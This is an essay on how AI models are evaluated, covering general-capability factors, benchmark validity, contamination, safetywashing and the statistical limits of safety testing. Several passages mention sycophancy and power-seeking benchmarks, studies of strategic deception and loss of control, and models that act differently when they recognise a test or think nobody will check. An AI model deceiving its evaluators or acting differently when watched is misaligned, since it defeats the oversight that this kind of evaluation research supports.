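If scores on different tests rise and fall together, a general measure can provide most of the information that specific tests would, with less testing. Otherwise, evaluators need to measure each ability separately. Psychologists have had the same dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a "general intelligence" to explain this. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that most psychologists accept the pattern but still disagree about its cause.

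### Four models and four tests

Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that account for most of the differences between scores. Suppose four models take four tests:

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The models rank in roughly the same order on each test. Law scores have a correlation of 0.8 with scores on each of the other tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The weakest correlations, both 0.4, are between maths and coding and between maths and reading.

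One way to find the general factor is principal component analysis. An analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are about 0.58 for law, 0.48 each for coding and reading, and 0.44 for maths. The weighted sum has a variance of 2.93, so a single number per model accounts for 73% of the variation in the table.

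The 73% means anyone who knows a model's law score can make a reasonable guess at its coding score. It doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Model D might do well because it is bigger or newer, or because its developer bought training data for all four subjects.

The remaining 27% can also matter a great deal. Model C has a higher general score than model B, but B scored 60 in maths and C only 40. A pharmacy that needs a model to check doses should probably choose B over C.

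### The studies

Early results disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. They were not independent, since comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), according to a later review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

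Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in the models' test scores. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

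The general factor explained 66% of the variation in the models' scores, whereas in people it usually explains 40% to 50%. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects their scores less. The 12 tests also didn't measure spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor.

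Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reported a single factor across eight tests in Danish. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues extracted one from 12 benchmarks to compare it with safety scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor across 156 models. The lowest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

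| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. A separate factor seemed to divide models good at long reasoning from models good at recall.

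This account is plausible, but the later group contained only four models. With four models and four tests, the main factor has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, so we can learn little from the 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The 75% from 156 models is better evidence, and suggests the general factor is still strong.

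### One scale for many benchmarks

A strong general factor has a practical use. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones, so models released several years apart rarely have informative scores on the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked the benchmarks through the models that had taken more than one of them. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

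score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The formula is the one item response theory uses for exams, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 3, the formula predicts that they would score about 18%, 50% and 84%, respectively.

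The single number predicted real scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, which was not in the data. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62% of that variation.

Ho and colleagues say that capability is "of course" not really a single number, and their prediction errors show where treating it as one fails. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, without any change in the models.

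The scale is most useful for following progress over time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so the scale would need support from other evidence to serve as an early warning. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

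### Size, data and money

If a school gives reading and arithmetic tests to everyone from age five to fifteen, the scores will correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at both. The correlation would be weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Studies of language models have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

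Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values it learns in training). Size therefore accounts for about 29% of the differences in general ability. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, reflects both its size and how much data it learns from. Among models without chat training, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between compute and general capability, so ranking these models by either measure gives almost the same order.

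Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and developers work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer compares this with a theory the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. If every test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, scores will correlate even if no general ability exists.

The cause of the correlation between scores matters little for forecasting them, as long as it persists. It matters more when a developer deliberately changes one thing. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking but left it a strong programmer, so a general score would have been a poor guide to what had changed.

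Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

Epoch AI's own analysis gives weak support to the contingent world. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller one that it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains apparently did not carry over to mathematics.

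A better check would be an unusual test that no developer had prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, came close when it was new. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it despite its skill at mathematics, which is hard to explain if one general ability lies behind both scores. The next models did far better, but by then developers had seen the public games, so the improvement is consistent with there being one general ability or not.

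### Safety tests that track capability

If most scores rise together, a safety score may rise only because models are getting more capable. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024. They gave each chat model a general capability score based on 12 capability benchmarks, scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and calculated how strongly each test's scores correlated with the capability scores. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

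| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as organ transplants | 0.33 |
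| Human jailbreaks | Resists messages meant to override its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its ETHICS score by training a bigger model, without any safety work, and present the higher score as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". A buyer who already knows how capable the model is would learn little from the score.

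The way a test is scored can be enough to make a measure of calibration track accuracy instead. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always says it is certain, while another is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. The second is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so a doctor would know when to check its answers. But the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and it gives the overconfident model the better score (0.10 against 0.24, where lower is better). Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

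A safety property can correlate with capability and still matter. Patients benefit when a model repeats fewer medical myths, even if the improvement came from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either, since the results of a coin toss would also be unrelated to capability.

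The results broadly separate knowledge from propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI records what it chooses to do. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with general capability. Later experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues support the distinction.

The weapons result suggests the opposite. More capable models knew much more that could help an attacker, so a general score is a useful warning of dangerous knowledge. It is less useful for judging how much practical help a model would give, as Anthropic's expert panel found with Mythos 5.1.

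All these correlations come from models available in 2024, such as Llama 3, and they can change. One language test, ANLI, consists of questions chosen because they fooled the leading models of the time. It may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 the correlation between the two was 0.82. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck the correlations as training methods change.

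### Measuring abilities

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a middle course between testing single tasks and testing for AGI. They want to measure abilities that many tasks share, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and use the results to predict how a model will do on new tasks. Their method, ADeLe, appears in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

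The ADeLe Team chose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities change slowly and psychologists spent decades building varied tests. AI models change every few months. If every current model can spell, spelling explains none of the differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. The team argues that different studies found one, two or three factors because the models keep changing and the tests are narrow.

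The team also calls it inconsistent to describe models' abilities as "jagged" while saying that models have only one to three underlying capabilities. This is an overstatement, because a model can be good at law and bad at arithmetic even when one factor explains 75% of the variation.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how long it takes). Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, and that share falls tenfold with each further level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

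After a model takes the test, the researchers measure each ability by keeping only the questions on which no other demand is higher and plotting the success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half the questions right. In an example from the paper's 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that share would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

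Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above the level 2 or lower that a typical GSM8K question demands, but close to the 4 or 5 that the hard OlymMATH questions demand.

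The profiles of 15 models also provide evidence on whether there is a general factor. Larger models mainly knew more. Training models to reason at length improved their logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, their ability to work out what other people think, even in quite small models. This evidence fits Krakauer's suggestion that recall and reasoning have begun to separate, and it doesn't depend on a factor analysis of four models. But the 15 models came from only three families.

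The researchers next tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They trained a simple statistical program on the question's ratings and the model's earlier results. To score the program, they took pairs of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, and counted how often the program had given the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the prediction, because every question would get the same chance.

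| Questions to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

On new tasks, a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.79, so ADeLe's advantage there was small. Its advantage was larger on new benchmarks, and its probabilities were also more accurate. Its predictions are easier to understand because a user can see which demand exceeds the model's ability. But a score of 0.75 means the program put one pair in four in the wrong order. A hospital that used it to decide which cases to give to a model would still see many unexpected results.

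The scales need more work before they're used as a standard. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne task, in which one character doesn't know that another has moved her marble, may be level 4 for understanding other minds. The rule of thumb implies that only about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve it, yet most children can by about age five. The researchers say that the scales have yet to be properly calibrated.

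ADeLe also has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Models that now prove famous conjectures would be near or beyond the top of several scales, where ADeLe has little data to tell them apart. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to select smaller sets of questions, which makes testing cheaper but doesn't supply harder questions. ADeLe's current version also covers only text and leaves out propensities, although the researchers want others to add scales for safety and fairness.

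## Whether tests measure what they are named for

The small DeepSeek model scored very differently on GSM8K and OlymMATH, although both are tests of mathematical reasoning. This shows that a test's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so anyone who relies on the name needs further evidence.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model answers 72% of 200 logic puzzles correctly. Its developer announces that it can reason and will reason well on new problems.

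The 72% may not even hold for other puzzles of the same kind. With 200 questions, chance alone gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so a rival that scores 76% may be no better. The puzzles also have to be a fair sample of their kind and new to the model. If the model had memorised the answers to 30% of them and could solve 60% of puzzles it hadn't seen, it would score

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

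To conclude from puzzle results that a model "can reason", the developer has to define reasoning. Otherwise, nobody can say which puzzles belong in the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a method from the social sciences in which researchers start with everything people might mean by a word and settle on one explicit meaning before writing any questions. If reasoning were defined as drawing conclusions that follow from stated premises, a puzzle that depends on knowing that penguins can't fly would not belong in the test.

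The developer also has to rule out that the model got the right answers by some means other than reasoning. *Measurement Without Validity* describes two kinds of evidence for this. Convergent evidence shows that scores on the test rise and fall with scores on other tests of reasoning. Discriminant evidence shows that they don't rise and fall with scores on unrelated tests, such as spelling.

Convergent evidence is weaker for language models than it looks, since two tests may agree only because both track model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, accounts for this with a statistical model in which size helps predict a language model's capabilities, and those capabilities predict its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. The resulting capability estimates predicted scores on left-out benchmarks better than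 those from an existing method that ignored measurement error. But tests can also agree because they share a bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. For example, reasoning tests copied from the same puzzle book would agree closely even if they measured reasoning poorly.

The claim that a model will reason well on new problems is a prediction. The best evidence for it is success on problems that differ from the test puzzles and that evaluators chose before seeing the results. Testing whether that success carries over to real users requires separate trials.

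### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often researchers provide this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

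| Weakness | Share |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A disputed or unclear definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Questions chosen only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Questions chosen partly for that reason | A further 27.0% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 46.6% |

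On these figures, about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The paper is inconsistent, because its recommendations give the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, which would lower the 41%.

Convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they are easy to get, can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore wouldn't show how well it handles numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

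The exact percentages are uncertain because agreement between the two experts who independently coded 46 of the papers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't cover most of the tests that developers now use to check for dangerous capabilities.

A test can be good even if the paper describing it has gaps. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" for school maths questions, although its creators did not analyse the models' errors. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning, since the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and they suggest measuring how much each skill contributes. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic reviewer who called the team's recommendations in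 some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen without intent to cheat, because people post benchmark questions online and developers train on text from the internet. Bean and colleagues describe a slower version, in which developers keep whichever techniques raise their scores on a popular benchmark, so their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's.

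A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and then runs tests on the result. For a while it was one of the main measures of programming ability. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce original human-written bug fixes.

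These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts the original fix but rejects other working solutions, a model that remembers the fix would pass, while a model that worked out a different solution would fail. Differences among the highest scores might therefore reflect memory more than programming ability.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes it easier to detect whether a benchmark has ended up in training data. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes like the ones OpenAI found.

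### How wording and assumptions change the result

Even with new questions and correct marking, the same answers can support different conclusions. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, by Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT, shows this by applying four theories from educational testing to the same seven small open models.

| Theory | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average share of correct answers |
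| Item response theory | One underlying ability, allowing for the difficulty of each question |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Mastery of several separate skills |
| Bayesian network | Mastery of several skills that can depend on one another |

One task asks which of four films is most like *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*. An AI model might choose badly because it reasons poorly about people's tastes or because it lacks information about *Lamerica*, one of the options. Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnostic model did not include world knowledge as a separate skill, so it attributed poor answers to weak social reasoning. Their Bayesian network, which did include it, gave the AI models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

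The choice of theory had less effect on which model ranked first, since classical test theory and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. It matters more for judging what a model is good at, because a developer could present the same model's social skills as strong or weak depending on which diagram of skills it drew. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar problem, because which score people quoted depended on the choice of harness.

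Jo and Wilson also gave the models 20 rewordings of each question and compared the average score with the score on the original wording. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points. On questions about cause and effect, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored higher than one with 4 billion on the original wording, but lower when scores were averaged over the rewordings.

When people take a test, examiners can often treat misread questions as random errors that cancel out over a long exam. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI, because a model's errors can depend systematically on a question's phrasing. The same few people usually write a whole benchmark in a similar style, so adding more of their questions wouldn't remove the bias.

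The effect was generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at up to about 8 points on the film questions and somewhat more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Current models may be affected even less, but that is a guess. Some of the measured shift may also come from faulty rewordings, such as one in the paper that asks whether "bear" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", when both do.

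Averaging a model's scores over different wordings of a prompt gives a good estimate of the performance ordinary users will get. Someone testing for a dangerous capability should instead look for the wording that works best, because an attacker will do the same.

### Tests designed for people

Many AI tests come from exams, intelligence tests and questionnaires written for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that using these tests on AI is a mistake even when the model's answers are genuine. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

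A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its designers try the questions on a sample of people and keep those whose answers follow the trait they want to measure. A score has meaning because of that work, and the work covers only the kind of people in the sample. To use the test on another group, researchers need to establish measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the level of the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. In words, two test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A test fails this condition if a clumsy translation makes a French speaker seem shyer than an equally outgoing English speaker.

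Sühr and colleagues checked one item from a standard personality questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the figure was about 6%. They had to exclude 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because the model gave the same answer to them every time.

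This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between 100 runs of one model. If a psychologist asked one person the same questions 100 times, the small changes in the answers would reveal little about personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute and that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. The experiment shows that invariance can't be assumed, but differences between models could still follow the human pattern.

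Their warning about average scores is more convincing. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 out of 5, to every item. If half of the items are reversed, so that agreeing counts against the trait, those answers are scored as 2 and the average is 3. In one sample, people's averages on the five main traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look typically human even though its answers didn't depend on the questions.

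For tests of ability, the objection applies less to the answers than to what people infer from them, since a correct proof is correct whoever writes it. When a person passes the bar exam, we also assume that they know better than to invent a court case, because nearly everyone who can pass does. Language models could pass the exam while still making up cases. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming punished for citing cases that an AI had made up.

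MMLU, a widely used test of AI models' knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a simple average across all questions gives law almost six times more weight than chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on law, but few people would say this had made the model more generally intelligent.

Sühr and colleagues accept the argument that benchmarks are useful for comparing models with one another, because rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch, even though the scores change. But they add that this stability depends on the models having the same training data, so it is little help when comparing a model with a person.

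### Broad labels and narrow ones

Schemes for scoring AGI have this problem too. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components come from a theory of human abilities, and abilities that are separate in people may not be separate in models, as Ilić and Gignac found with knowledge and reading. DeepMind's plan to give people and models the same tasks would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show that the tasks measure the same ability in both.

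Much of the evidence in these schemes is still valid despite the objection if people read it literally. A model that can't recall an address it saw that morning has failed at something useful, whatever the right theory of memory is. But matching an adult's score on a memory test doesn't show that a model has the rest of an adult's memory.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) made a broader case against general benchmarks before chatbots became popular. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has one room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argued that benchmarks claiming to measure general ability are just as arbitrary. The tasks in GLUE, a test of "general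 language understanding", were chosen from 30 proposals after an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered partly by licensing and file format. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a test of object recognition, came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that no dataset can measure general ability and that adding more tasks wouldn't help. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent a whole country because pollsters know who lives there and can draw a fair sample. A broad test could work the same way if its designers had a list of everything it was supposed to cover. Nobody has such a list for "language understanding", and the prospects are worse for "general intelligence". Models have become far more versatile since 2021, but that doesn't solve this problem.

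Raji and colleagues recommended testing concrete, well-defined tasks instead, but a narrow label can still be vague. "Cyber skill" might mean finding flaws in source code, turning a known flaw into a working attack, moving through a company's network or writing a convincing phishing email. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the rest. The British and American institutes described their Chrome test as exploiting known flaws in part of the browser, which made the result much easier to interpret than the word "cyber" would have.

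Some safety properties are harder to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and situational awareness. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered its full scope and would hold outside the experiment. They found no study sound enough on all three counts to support a strong judgment that a model had one of the properties. They stress that this reflects weak evidence and doesn't mean the risk is low.

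For deception, the main doubt was whether models were pursuing a goal or repeating a familiar pattern in an artificial situation. For situational awareness, it was whether a model that correctly answers questions about itself knows what it is or has memorised the facts. The ratings also depended on how strict the raters were. The existence of situational awareness was rated "highly implausible" under strict scoring and could be "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. Uuk and colleagues covered models available up to mid-2025, so newer systems may differ, but the question of what "deception" and "situational awareness" mean will remain even as models improve.

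People who favour targeted evaluation can reply that a narrow claim is at least easier to check and correct. This is true when everyone can agree beforehand what counts as a failure and can see when one happens. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of a 2016 system that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Researchers compared its answers with those of eye specialists, and the good results supported using it only for that task. SWE-bench Verified also meets this condition. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation, but any programmer can run a rejected solution and see whether it works.

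Even a test with a narrow name may not measure what it is named for if the property can't be observed directly. Two researchers could watch a model give a false answer and still disagree about whether it was deceiving anyone. They would do better to report what they saw, for example that the model gave the false answer more often when the context suggested that nobody would check.

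## Whether a set of tests can cover what matters

A hospital could test its medical model on drug doses, X-rays and discharge letters with tests that all measure what they claim to, and still miss a failure that harms a patient. Perhaps nobody thought to test for it, it was too rare to show up, or the tests were too easy to expose it. Better construct validity doesn't solve these coverage problems.

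### Dangers that nobody listed

Targeted evaluation starts from a list of dangers, so it mostly finds dangers on that list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the consequences in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Developers often defend a model with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe. These arguments tend to rest on the assumptions that a model probably can't do a dangerous task if it fails the task in testing, and that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does.

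Barnett and Thiergart reject both assumptions. Completing a task shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails may only have had poor tools. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo was tested on exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. It exploited 5% of them with the original harness, a result that would have made it seem nearly harmless. A team at Google then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

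Better elicitation helps only with abilities that evaluators have in mind. Models learn from very different material than people do, so a language model that also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that no scientist had considered. Evaluators can't train a model to reveal such an ability, because they have no examples of the threat. They also can't make a fixed list of abilities for a model that learns new skills during use.

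Abilities that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Looking up a company's staff, writing friendly emails and building web pages are ordinary office skills, but someone with all three can run a phishing campaign. Even the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 form 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more. Evaluators can avoid testing every combination by testing complete attacks, as the British and American institutes did with their 32-step attack on a simulated network, but they can only test attacks that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might narrowly fail every part of an attack and then learn what it lacks from examples in the conversation.

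Warning signs can fail too. A developer that tests every few months might miss the interval between the warning and the danger, or one improvement in training might produce both at once.

Barnett and Thiergart show convincingly that tests can't prove a model safe. But they go too far in denying that failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, since a well-equipped model's failure on an easy test is informative. They partly accept this for misuse, where testers only have to be better than the attackers. That is realistic against amateurs but much harder against governments, and harder still once anyone can download the model. They make no such allowance for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers failed to bring out.

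Some evaluators now use evidence other than tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal information from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such access could reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for, because staff may come across it in their ordinary work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

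### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose testers put 1,000 requests to the medical model and get no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would produce so clean a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

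p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, up to about 30,000 of those uses could go wrong.

The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time and then fail about 1,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million tests without a failure. They might be able to mark that many answers by computer, but not with a panel of doctors.

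The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but AI failures tend to cluster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore often adds little information. If the 1,000 medical tests were 100 questions asked ten times each, they might provide only slightly more information than 100 independent trials. The bound would then be close to 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

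Faulty tests also matter more when failures are rare. METR doesn't estimate which tasks a model can complete 99% of the time, partly because it would need many more tasks and because broken ones would distort the result. If one task in a hundred were broken, a perfect model would appear to fail 1% of the time.

The most doubtful assumption is that real use resembles the tests. Testers may write clear, complete questions, while a patient writing at three in the morning may leave out a symptom. Suppose the tests omit a kind of use, such as conversations in a minority language, that makes up 1% of 10 million daily uses. Passing all 1,000 tests puts no limit on how many of those 100,000 uses go wrong.

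Attackers deliberately violate the assumption by searching for failures. When they find one, they can repeat it and show others how. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in 10 million conversations could then happen thousands of times in an afternoon. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also violates the assumption. More tests of the same kind lower the bound only for uses that resemble those tests.

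### Tests that run out of difficulty

Coverage can also shrink over time, as models become too good for the tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided it by the uncertainty in that gap, SE:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

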